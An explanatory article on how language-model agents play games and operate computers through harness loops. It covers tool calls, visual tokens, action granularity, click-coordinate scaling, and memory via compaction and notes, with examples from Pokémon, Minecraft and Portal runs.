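# Language models controlling games and physical devices through tool loops

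## What turns a text-trained model into one that acts?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Since 2022, people have used such models to play video games, operate desktop computers and direct robots. To do this, they wrap the model in an ordinary program that gives it a description or picture of the current situation, carries out the action it writes in reply, and returns the result. The program repeats this cycle thousands of times if the task needs it. The program is called the harness, or by some writers a scaffold, and the repeated cycle is called the agent loop.

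### From text to a button press

Language models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software converts the prompt into a list of integers, the model generates new integers one at a time, and software converts those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the broad knowledge of such models to training on a single task, predicting the next token from the tokens before it, across web pages, books, code and dialogue.

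In the usual design, described in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision encoder turns a screenshot into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for its own tokens, and the model processes them together with the text. Many encoders first cut the image into small squares, for instance 16 pixels on a side, and compute one vector per square, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The model receives the resulting "visual tokens" rather than a written caption, and their number limits how much detail it gets. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 3, an image of 896 by 896 pixels gives 4,096 squares, which averaging reduces to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers an area of 56 by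 56 pixels. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counts one token for every 28-by-28-pixel square. By that rule, a Game Boy screen at its original 160 by 144 pixels would use 36 tokens, or 288 if the harness first enlarges it threefold.

The output side is simpler, because it stays text. Whoever builds the harness writes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and includes the list in the prompt. To act, the model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names one of these tools and fills in its inputs. In a game it might look like this:

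`{"name": "press_buttons", "input": {"buttons": ["up"]}}`

The harness picks out the tool's name and inputs, finds the matching function in its own code and runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's description and any result that comes back, but not the code behind the tool. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather lookup for San Francisco, which has the same structure as the button press above. A call that closes a robot's gripper could have that structure too. The effect of a tool call depends entirely on the function that somebody has connected to the tool's name.

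Models need training to write good tool calls. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with a handful of standard tools, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. "Text-trained" is therefore a slight simplification for current models, which have had some practice at acting, though usually not with the particular game or device they are controlling.

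### The agent loop

In pseudocode, a harness for a game comes down to this:

```
history = [instructions, goal, list of tools]
observation = screenshot(game)

repeat:
    add observation to history
    reply = model(history)         # text, usually with a tool call
    add reply to history
    if reply has no tool call:
        stop
    result = run(reply.tool_call)  # for example: press "up"
    observation = result + screenshot(game)
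    if history is nearly too long:
        shorten history
```

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets Claude operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its Python loop is hardly longer, and it caps the number of passes so that a model that keeps calling tools can't run up an unlimited bill.

Suppose the player's character in a Pokémon game is standing in the street, facing the door of a house. The harness takes a screenshot, adds it to the history and sends everything to the model. The model generates a sentence or two of reasoning (the character is just below the door, so walking up should lead inside) and then a tool call containing "up". The harness holds down the emulator's up button for a fraction of a second, waits for the animation to finish and takes a new screenshot, which shows a room with a table. The model has no evidence that the move worked until the harness sends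 it that screenshot at the start of the next pass.

The action may have failed, and the model has to notice this by comparing the second screenshot with what it expected. If the screenshot shows the same street, perhaps the character was one step too far to the left, or what looked like a door was part of the wall. An outside analysis of an early Pokémon harness, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, describes such a case. Claude's notes placed the character in front of the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, but the building was a house. Claude corrected the mistake a few steps later, after its attempts to enter failed. But models do not always check whether an action worked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if it had, and recommends explicitly instructing Claude to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after each step.

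One pass through this loop is a turn, and a turn may contain several button presses. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.) The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next unless it is in the history, so in the basic version the harness resends the whole history every turn. That history has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output combined. If each turn added 500 tokens, a 200,000-token window would be full after 400 turns. A long role-playing game takes tens of thousands of turns, which is why the pseudocode needs its last two lines.

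### What one screen leaves out

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework older than language models. At each step *t*, the environment is in some state *s*, the full set of facts that determine what can happen next. The player takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The state is hidden from the player, who receives an observation *o* whose probability depends on the state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the player's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

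In Pokémon Red, the hidden state is everything in the console's memory, including the character's position, the health of every creature in the team, the contents of the bag, and many markers for which trainers the player has beaten and which conversations have taken place. The observation is a screenshot plus whatever the harness adds, and the actions are the tool calls. A run with a model that has finished training usually has no reward function. The goal, to complete the game, is just stated in a sentence of the instructions, and people judge progress afterwards by milestones such as badges.

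Apart from a few matters such as castling rights, a chess player who joins mid-game can find the best move from the board alone. A Pokémon screen shows only a few metres of a large map, and two identical screens can call for opposite moves. A character in a cave corridor should go left if the right-hand branch has already turned out to be a dead end, but the screen doesn't show that. Li and colleagues therefore define the player's policy as a function of the history, π(*a* | *h*), where *h* contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards, plus the latest observation. For a language model, the history is the text and images in its context window, so its next decision can't draw on anything that has dropped out of the window unless the model saved it elsewhere.

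A harness can also read facts such as position or health from the emulator's memory and give them to the model in words. This game-state text makes the game more observable and changes the difficulty of the task a good deal.

### Systems trained on one game, or on robots

Long before language models controlled games, computers learned to play them well through reinforcement learning. In this method, a network starts out acting more or less at random, receives a score and adjusts its weights so that actions which led to higher scores become more likely. DeepMind's Atari agents of 2013 learned from screen pixels, with separate training for each game. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with records of human games and improved by playing against itself. Such a network outputs a score or probability for each move in a fixed set and cannot do anything outside that set.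 It also cannot use written instructions, so an agent trained on Breakout could not learn chess from an explanation of the rules.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays in a harness, so anything it learns about the game during the run exists only as text, in the history or in notes. But it starts with general knowledge, including some about the game. In an interview for Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, the Anthropic employee David Hershey explained that Claude had no special training for Pokémon Red, but that its knowledge included the names of the gym leaders (the game's bosses) and the order in which a player must beat them. A language model is also slower than a small game-playing network, which can choose a move for every frame. In early 2025, Claude wrote a paragraph before pressing a button or two, and received no input between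 screenshots.

The two methods differ less than they used to, because laboratories now also train language models with reinforcement learning, including on tasks with tools. The remaining difference is whether the system practised on the game it is playing. Robotics has a counterpart to the specialised game player, a network that engineers train on recordings of robots and that outputs movements directly instead of naming a function for other software to run.

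### ReAct, Voyager and a public Pokémon run

The agent loop took its familiar form in October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) proposed that a model should alternate between reasoning and acting. In most earlier work, models either reasoned to an answer without checking anything or produced actions without written reasoning. ReAct added a second kind of output, the thought, which has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It is added to the context, where it can help with later steps, for example by splitting a task into parts or recording which part is done.

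Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores with commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". They used Google's PaLM model without further training and put two worked examples in the prompt. With the best of six prompts, the model completed 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed. The six prompts with thoughts averaged 57%, and even the worst of them (48%) beat the best one without. A specialised agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%.

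It is doubtful that *ReAct* worked because it alternated reasoning with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested this explanation on later models, and it did not hold up. In ALFWorld, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better when the prompt gave the reasoning without interleaving it with the actions, and they did as well or better when weak or even irrelevant guidance replaced the thoughts. These results are a serious objection to *ReAct*'s explanation, but not to the loop in which the model acts, gets an observation and acts again. Nearly every later harness has kept that loop.

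*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) made each action a program. OpenAI's GPT-4 played Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, by writing short JavaScript programs. One program could mine wood, make planks and craft a tool, so a single decision covered a long stretch of play. If a program failed, the harness returned the error message or feedback from the game, such as a shortage of two planks, and GPT-4 tried again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4, given a separate prompt, judged whether the task was complete. The harness saved successful programs in a skill library and retrieved the five most relevant for each new task.

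Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made iron tools in all three attempts and diamond tools in one, while the paper's adaptation of ReAct did not make even a wooden tool. Removing the second prompt, which did the checking, cut the item count by 73%. The skill library seems to have mattered less early in the game. Without it, Voyager still made iron tools in every attempt, though it took 29 rounds on average instead of 21, and it never made diamond tools.

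These numbers reflect little of the model's ability in perception or motor control. GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so the harness described health, inventory and nearby blocks in words, and an existing library, Mineflayer, turned commands such as "mine this block" into movement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and for that reason they did not compare Voyager with systems that play Minecraft from pixels.

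Claude Plays Pokémon, which Anthropic streamed on Twitch from early 2025, added visual input. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the harness gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet screenshots, a basic memory and functions for pressing buttons, and let it play for tens of thousands of interactions. An ALFWorld chore might take fifty. Viewers could watch the model's failures live, including days stuck in a single cave. Later Claude models finished the game, according to *On getting unstuck*.

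Hershey, who led the project, told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that this would have tested only how well it follows instructions. He wanted to give Claude as little help as possible, but he had the harness read the game's memory because Claude so often misread the screen. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, the first version of the stream also had a navigation tool that let Claude name a spot on the screen and used ordinary pathfinding code to work out the route and press the buttons.

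## What does the model see, and what can it do each turn?

Anyone building a harness has to decide what to show the model each turn and which actions to offer it. For the Pokémon stream, Hershey showed the model facts from the game's memory and gave it a navigation tool. Either decision can make a hard game much easier, so "the model finished the game" is difficult to interpret without knowing both.

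### One turn of a small harness

Hershey also published a starter version of *Claude Plays Pokemon* as open code, and it is small enough to describe whole. It runs Pokémon Red in PyBoy, an emulator (a program that imitates the Game Boy). One file wraps the emulator so that other code can take screenshots and press buttons. A second file reads facts from the emulator's memory, and a third contains the loop that calls Claude. One turn goes like this:

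1. The harness takes a screenshot.
2. It reads the game state from memory.
3. It sends both to Claude.
4. Claude replies with an explanation and commands for the emulator.
5. The harness carries out the commands and starts again.

By default the program stops after ten turns, which is enough to check that everything works.

The harness behind the public stream sent the same two kinds of input. Part of its game-state text, for a character in the Mt. Moon cave, looked roughly like this:

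```
Location: MT MOON B1F (5, 8)
Money: $2351
Badges: BOULDER
WARTORTLE   Level: 20, HP: 28/59
```

A human player could look up the money, badges and health by opening a menu with a few button presses, but the game never shows players the coordinates (5, 8). The coordinates let the model check its last move by comparing two pairs of numbers. If it pressed "up" and the position is still (5, 8), something is in the way. Without the coordinates, it would have to notice that two pictures are the same.

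### From bare screenshots to bare text

In the hardest condition, vision-only, the model sees the game only through the screen. In *The Brave Wanderer*, an account of Claude playing a fan-made Pokémon game, the harness gave Claude one screenshot and the notes Claude had written each turn, along with a single tool for pressing buttons. The harness doesn't compensate for any of the model's weaknesses, so the model has to find its character, work out which tiles block the way, read the dialogue and judge whether its last action did anything. When it goes wrong, an observer often can't tell whether it misread the screenshot or planned badly.

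A harness can also add markings to the screenshot before sending it. A numbered grid is meant to help a model that recognises an object but can't locate it precisely, since the model can read off a coordinate instead of estimating a distance. Labels leave the model with even less to work out. If the harness colours the walkable tiles, for example, the model doesn't have to distinguish floor from wall itself.

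Drawing a bare grid over the screen may not help the model much. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that a coordinate grid over desktop screenshots did not reliably improve Claude's click accuracy, and that cutting the screenshots into smaller pieces didn't help either. But a desktop button can be anywhere, while a Pokémon screen is ten tiles wide and nine high, and the character moves one whole tile at a time. Grid lines there would mark actual units of movement, so they might help more, though Anthropic's desktop test doesn't show whether they would.

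Game-state text makes up for misread screenshots and saves the model from having to read small print, open menus and keep track of its position, but a list of facts conveys the layout of a room poorly. Nous Research, an AI company, instructs its Hermes agent to fetch both the text and a screenshot on every turn of a Pokémon game, because "RAM state gives numbers, vision gives spatial awareness" (RAM is the console's working memory). The company also tells the agent to take a new screenshot after every sequence of moves and describes this check as the most important step.

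The last option is to give the model only text, as Voyager does. The model then doesn't have to interpret images, but it still has to reason about space. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open Qwen3 models on mazes between 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 cells. Each maze was a table of words, with "wall", "floor" or "exit" in each cell, and the models had to give the coordinates of the player's character. They did poorly, and the smallest failed entirely, although the text contained the answer.

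A likely reason is that a model receives the table as one long line. In a maze ten cells wide, the cell to the right is the next entry, but the cell below is ten entries later, and the model has to count to find it. The largest of the four models has 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Leading models have far more and probably do better. The models also sometimes won even when they located themselves poorly. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that they relied on relative position, such as the exit being further down and to the right.

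### From one button to "go there"

The simplest action is a single button press. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, the player chooses a single action from a short numbered list. One action undoes a move, and another needs x and y coordinates between 0 and 63. With single actions, the model has to break every plan into individual steps and use a full turn for each one, so many harnesses accept a short sequence instead. The tool on the Pokémon stream took a list such as up, up, right, A, with pauses where needed.

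A pathfinding tool, like the one on the stream, takes over more of the model's work. A standard method is breadth-first search. The code starts at the character's tile and marks every walkable tile one step away, then every unmarked walkable tile one step from those, and so on until it reaches the target. It then traces the marks backwards to get a shortest route, which the harness converts into button presses. This compensates for a model that bumps into walls or struggles to walk around a corner. The search needs a map of walkable tiles, so the model benefits indirectly from game-state information on every trip, though it may never see the map itself.

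How much work such a tool saves depends on the destinations it accepts. On the stream, Claude could only choose a spot visible on the current screen, and it still had to discover which way led through a cave. MCP Directory, a catalogue of tools for language models, lists a Pokémon Red tool with a wider reach. Its "navigate" function takes a destination from a prepared list and walks there, provided that the tool has pathfinding data for the maps involved. Here somebody has done the exploring in advance. The function then returns one of four results:

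- "arrived";
- "battle", if a wild creature interrupted the walk;
- "stuck", if it couldn't reach the destination;
- "error", if it doesn't know the destination or finds no path.

Each result includes the full game state. The instructions advise the model to go back to pressing buttons if navigation fails, and to use them for conversations, menus and errands inside buildings.

A program is the most powerful kind of action because it can respond to the game as it runs. Voyager's programs could do this with loops and conditions between calls to GPT-4. A sequence of button presses can't adjust in this way, because the model chooses every press before the first one takes effect.

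### How many moves before looking again

Long sequences of presses save time and money. Walking thirty tiles takes thirty turns at one press per turn but only three at ten presses per turn, and fewer turns also fill the context window more slowly. But the model chooses every press in a sequence before seeing the result of the first, which engineers call open-loop control.

If each move has the expected effect with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* moves works as intended with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, that is 86% for three moves, 60% for ten and 46% for fifteen. After the first unexpected result, the remaining moves may do harm. If a wild creature attacks during a walk through tall grass, the harness sends the remaining presses of "up" to the battle menu. Nous Research tells its agent to send two to four actions at a time, not ten to fifteen.

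Jiwatode and colleagues found the opposite in maze games. They had four models plan one, five or ten moves per call in three games with five levels each. In the first game the player only had to reach an exit, while the other two added keys and locked doors. Each model was tested with and without extra reasoning, and with and without a structured description of the rules. They ran each combination twice, for about 480 games per plan length.

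| Moves planned per call | Games won | Mean time per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 53.1 seconds |
| 5 | 26.2% | 40.3 seconds |
| 10 | 31.0% | 29.9 seconds |

Longer plans won more often and took less time per move. Jiwatode and colleagues had expected planning ahead to make a model work out a coherent route once, whereas a model that decides one move at a time can lose track of its position a little more with each call. (Whether the models reasoned before answering mattered more than plan length, with 43.3% of games won against 7.8%.)

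This is consistent with the advice from Nous Research, because nothing else moves in these mazes and every action has a fixed effect. Here *p* depends only on whether the model has read the maze correctly. Looking again provides no new information, and each new call is another chance for the model to get confused. Jiwatode and colleagues warn that moving enemies or blocked routes could invalidate a plan made this way. They recommend that a model should output its plan together with the conditions for abandoning it. The navigation tool with the "battle" result has such a condition in its code. It walks as far as it can and returns control once something unexpected happens. A harness that stops early like this can safely use much longer actions than one that presses every button regardless.

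### Where a click lands

An action that includes a position can fail even if the model has understood the screen and chosen the right target. This is a common problem in computer use, where the model gives the coordinates of each click. The coordinates refer to the picture that the model received, which is often smaller than the real screen. The harness has to convert them:

screen *x* = model's *x* × (screen width ÷ picture width)

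The same rule applies to *y*, with heights. Suppose the screen is 2560 by 1440 pixels and the harness sends a picture reduced to 1280 by 720. If the model finds a button at (1000, 500) in the picture, the harness should click at (2000, 1000). Without the conversion, the click lands at (1000, 500) on the real screen, far above and to the left of the button. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, so a menu in that corner may work while a button at the bottom right never responds. This makes the fault look like bad judgement by the model.

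Sometimes the reduction happens without the programmer's knowledge. For the Claude 4.6 models of early 2026, Anthropic set limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total, and its servers shrink larger images before the model processes them. A 1920-by-1080 screenshot has about 2.07 million pixels, so it would shrink to roughly 1430 by 804. A button at (1600, 900) then appears to the model at about (1190, 670). If the model returns that position and the harness still assumes the original size, the click misses by about 400 pixels horizontally and 230 vertically. Anthropic calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Programmers can avoid it by shrinking the screenshot to a known size before sending it, then scaling the model's answer back up. Apple computers can cause a similar mismatch, because their screenshots often have twice as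 many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks.

Shrinking a screenshot also makes small targets harder to click. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840-by-2160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280-by-720 screenshot. For such targets, Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts, which need no coordinates, or a zoom function that lets the model request part of the screen at higher resolution before it clicks. A click can also seem to have missed when it worked. Some drop-down menus belong to the operating system rather than the web page, so a harness that captures only the browser's contents sends the model a screenshot without the open menu.

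In games with a pointer, a harness that resizes the image also has to rescale the model's coordinates. If it enlarges an ARC-AGI-3 board tenfold so that the model can see it better, it has to divide the model's coordinates by ten before passing them to the game.

Current models can carry out long desktop tasks through this kind of interface. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

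### Choosing moves, writing a player or writing the game

*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) contrasts having a model choose every action with two other uses, in which the model writes code beforehand and the code plays the game.

A model that chooses each action can respond to whatever appears, but every decision requires a slow and fairly expensive call to the model. Murphy adds that the moves are often weak, especially in unfamiliar games and against opponents.

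Alternatively, the model can use recordings of earlier play to write a function that takes in an observation and returns an action. The function then plays without the model. For a simple maze, it might just follow the left-hand wall. It needs almost no compute and responds immediately. Murphy considers this method good for simple environments but poor for contests with an opponent, where fixed rules have trouble with strategy. Voyager falls between these two uses, because GPT-4 wrote a program for each task but then looked at the result and chose the next task.

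In the third use, the model writes a program, called a code world model, that predicts the game. The program takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so it is an attempt to write the transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) as code. The model starts from the rules in ordinary language and from recorded games. Each recorded move serves as a test. In noughts and crosses, for example, the program passes if it takes the board and the move and returns the board that actually followed. The system counts the tests passed and returns the failures to the model as text, and the model revises its code. To avoid getting stuck on one bad draft, the system keeps many versions and repeatedly picks one to improve, choosing at random but favouring promising versions.

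Once the program predicts well, an older technique called Monte Carlo tree search chooses the moves. It uses the program to simulate many games from each possible move, then picks the move with the best average result. It simulates an opponent who plays the way it does. Because a simulated move needs no call to the language model, the search can examine far more positions than the model could discuss in words.

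This depends on accurate predictions, and some games are hard to predict. In a card game the player can't see the full state, so the model must also write a function that guesses the hidden cards from what has happened so far. Gin rummy was too difficult in Murphy's experiments. When the recordings didn't reveal the hidden cards either, the model needed hundreds of attempts to get its code right. A world model of Pokémon Red would have to reproduce every map, conversation and battle rule, which would mean rewriting much of the game.

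Murphy's more modest alternative predicts only whether a move is legal. The language model still proposes each move, and the learned code checks it before the game receives it. An illegal move can lose a game at once, and in a chess competition illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. In Murphy's tests, the check raised the share of Flash's chess moves that were legal from 84% to 100%, and all its moves were legal in each of the 145 text games in the evaluation. With the check, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, over 40 matches per game.

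For single-player games, Murphy then had the code choose the moves without any model. The code earned an average reward of 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. Running it cost practically nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost $640. In simple games, the best use of a language model may therefore be to write a program that plays without it. Projects that play long commercial games have so far mostly kept the model in the loop throughout.

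### GPT-6 Astra plays Portal

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game from 2007. The player carries a device that opens two linked holes in certain surfaces, and anything that enters one comes out of the other. Many puzzles depend on spatial orientation, and some require the player to use the speed of a fall to reach a distant platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze ran the experiment.

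CozyBlaze connected OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to a controller on the same computer. The controller operated Portal through a modified version of SourcePauseTool, software that can pause and resume the game. The game stayed paused while Astra was thinking. Each turn, Astra received a screenshot, the character's exact coordinates and the camera angle, according to Rocky (2026) in *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own*. It replied with a timed plan: how far to turn the view, how long to hold each direction key, and when to jump, crouch, pick something up or fire a portal. The controller ran the game while carrying out the plan, then paused it and returned a new screenshot.

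Astra's only instructions were to complete Portal and, later, to let the closing credits play. CozyBlaze gave no hints, never took over the controls, and switched off web search and the general tools for running commands and browsing. The run began at 5 p.m. on September 4, San Francisco time, and reached the credits 23 hours and 43 minutes later, after 3,336 tool calls. Astra worked at its highest reasoning setting. A capacity shortage at the service interrupted the session once, and Astra continued in a faster mode afterwards.

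The harness gave Astra its coordinates and camera angle, so it didn't have to estimate its position and direction from a picture. This helped because the automatic screenshots were only 360 pixels high. The pause removed all time pressure, so Astra could plan a portal shot even in mid-fall. Astra still had to work out from the pictures where the portals should go, or remember it from descriptions of the game in its training data.

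A single plan could contain up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds of play, but Astra seems to have used far less. With the pauses cut out, the video of the run lasts around two hours, or roughly two seconds of play per tool call, which suggests that Astra checked the game often. CozyBlaze cautioned against treating the run as a benchmark, and there was no second run without the position data, so it is unclear how much that data helped.

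The run would have cost $571.18 at list prices, but CozyBlaze's $200-a-month subscription covered it. The run used about 434.8 million tokens, or roughly 130,000 per tool call. About 98% were cached input, meaning text and images that Codex sent again as part of the history and that OpenAI's servers had already processed on an earlier turn.

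## How does the model remember a game longer than its context window?

A long role-playing game takes many more turns than the Portal run did, and the history that the harness resends each turn soon outgrows any current context window. The harness then has to remove or shorten part of that history, and that choice determines what the model can still use from earlier in the game.

### How fast the window fills

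A run from July 2026 provides real numbers. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, had Claude Fable 5 play Pokémon FireRed with only screenshots and its own notes. FireRed is a Game Boy Advance game with a screen of 240 by 160 pixels, which the harness doubled to 480 by 320. With one token per 28-by-28-pixel square and each division rounded up, as in Anthropic's *Vision*, a screenshot takes:

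⌈480 ÷ 28⌉ × ⌈320 ÷ 28⌉ = 18 × 12 = 216 tokens

The screenshot takes up less of a turn than the model's notes and replies. In the middle of Hu's run, a typical turn added 1,071 tokens to the history. Current Claude models have a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, which would fill after 934 turns at that rate.

Fable 5 needed 1,785 turns to win the first of the game's eight badges, and Hu estimates that the whole game would take tens of thousands. At 30,000 turns, the history would come to about 32 million tokens, including 6.5 million from screenshots. A harness that kept every screenshot would fail on turn 601, before it filled the context window, because a request to these models can include at most 600 images.

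A larger window would only postpone the problem, and it would be expensive to fill. Because the harness resends the history every turn, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Filling the million-token window once at Hu's rate would require sending about 470 million tokens in total. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, which lowers the cost but doesn't stop the growth in input. Models also become less accurate and worse at recalling details as the context gets longer, which Anthropic calls "context rot". Hu's harness shortened the history every 20 turns, when it held only about 20,000 tokens.

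### Dropping the oldest turns

The simplest method is to delete the oldest messages. Before each call, the harness checks the length of the history and, if it exceeds a set limit, removes messages from the beginning until the rest fits. The official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games used a limit of 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This method needs no extra call to the model, and it can't introduce errors because the remaining messages are unaltered.

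But the harness chooses what to delete by age alone. If someone in an early town mentions a fact that the player needs 5,000 turns later, the harness deletes it along with hundreds of steps through tall grass. OpenAI adds that the model spends much of the task with a nearly full window, which can slightly impair its performance.

Deleting old messages can also raise the cost. The servers can reuse cached text only if a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, and removing the oldest messages changes the beginning. A one-line mistake by Hu also changed the beginning, by leaving the list of tools, which comes first in the prompt, out of some calls. The servers then had to process the whole history again, which added costs equal to 24% of a run.

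### Compaction

Compaction replaces the old history with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes itself. In Hu's harness it works like this:

1. After 20 turns, the harness sends an extra request asking the model to pause and write a short progress summary.
2. The request asks where the character is, what the model was doing, what has worked or failed, and what it should do next.
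3. The harness deletes the whole history, including the screenshots.
4. It puts the summary in the history's place, and play continues until 20 more turns have accumulated.

Some harnesses also compact the summaries. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue in 2025, the harness replaced the actions with a summary every 100 turns and compacted those summaries every 1,000 turns. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer compaction as a setting in their services, so programmers don't have to build it.

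A summary can keep an important fact from thousands of turns ago, while deletion by age would remove it. But the model loses the pictures, the exact wording of dialogue and anything that seemed unimportant when it wrote the summary. Small losses add up over a long run. Hu's 2,000 turns involved about 100 compactions. If a fact had a 99% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the other compactions, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving all 100.

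Some models also write better summaries than others. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three Claude models on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Part of this difference is presumably due to the later models being better at searching. Sonnet 4.5's flat score is more informative, because it suggests that a larger compaction budget didn't help that model.

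### Notes

The harness stores notes outside the conversation, so they aren't summarised again at each compaction. The model writes a note by calling a tool the harness provides, and the harness saves the text and shows it again on later turns. In Hu's run, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge early on, searched along it, found a gap and wrote down that the character can cross ledges only downwards. The note survived dozens of compactions, and the model had no more trouble with ledges in that run.

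Harnesses differ in how the model edits its notes. Hu's tool overwrites the entire text each time, so the model must choose again what to keep with every update. The early Claude stream divided the notes into sections, such as current status and inventory, which Claude could edit separately. After each compaction, a second model reviewed the notes for contradictions and gaps. Hu reports that Anthropic removed this reviewer in a later version.

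A third design is a folder of files that the model opens when it needs them. Hu's notes are always in the model's context, so they use tokens every turn, even when they aren't relevant. A file in a folder uses almost no tokens until the model reads it, but the model may fail to open it when it is needed.

At the next compaction, the model loses anything it hasn't written in its notes. A note also usually gives a conclusion without the observations behind it, so the model can't easily check later whether the conclusion was justified.

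### Retained reasoning

Current models generate private reasoning before they reply or call a tool. Suppose a model playing a puzzle game reasons that a blue tile might be a switch and decides to step on it to see whether the gate opens. Its tool call contains only "right". If the harness then discards the reasoning, the model can see on the next turn that it moved right, but not why.

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept only a record of moves with brief comments, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning in the history, the model spent less time thinking before each action, learned better over the course of a game and followed more coherent strategies. Together with compaction, this change roughly tripled the model's score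 on the public games.

On Claude models that retain reasoning, it counts towards the context window like any other input, so the window fills sooner, and Anthropic bills for it on every later turn. Compaction eventually condenses the reasoning along with everything else. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to an earlier Claude model, it continues without the reasoning from Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's servers drop by default without notifying the programmer. This could happen in the middle of a run if the harness switches to a backup model.

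For Opus models before 4.5 and Sonnet models before 4.6, Anthropic's servers removed earlier reasoning by default, which left more room for the rest of the conversation. For later models, the servers keep it unless the programmer chooses otherwise.

### What useful notes contain

Anthropic compared the memory folders of two Claude models after each had played 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into directories and had won three gym badges.

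Sonnet 3.5 had used its folder to record what characters in the game said, whether or not it mattered. Two files covered nearly the same facts about caterpillar-like Pokémon. In one, the model wrote that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars, that only Weedle is poisonous, and that this information was "crucial for future encounters and battles". The only practical advice in that file was to visit a Pokémon Center after being poisoned.

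Opus 4.6 kept a file of lessons from its own failures. They included:

- A Bellsprout can put a Pokémon to sleep and then trap it, so the model should use the move Bite to defeat it quickly.
- The bag holds at most 20 items, so the model should throw away what it doesn't need before entering a dungeon.
- In mazes with tiles that spin the character around, different starting positions lead to different destinations, so the model should try every entrance.
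- On one basement floor, the wall at y = 16 is solid from x = 9 to x = 28, as checked at step 14,557.

The first three describe a situation and what to do in it. The fourth records a failed search precisely enough that the model doesn't need to repeat it, which is useful in a cave where most of the screen looks the same. It also records where and at which step the model checked, so the finding would be easy to test again.

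The comparison doesn't show how many of the three badges were due to better notes. Opus 4.6 is a stronger model overall, and a model that gets further in the game has more to write down. A fairer test gives the same model a task with and without a memory folder. On a variant of BrowseComp, the folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This supports the view that newer models use notes better, in addition to playing better.

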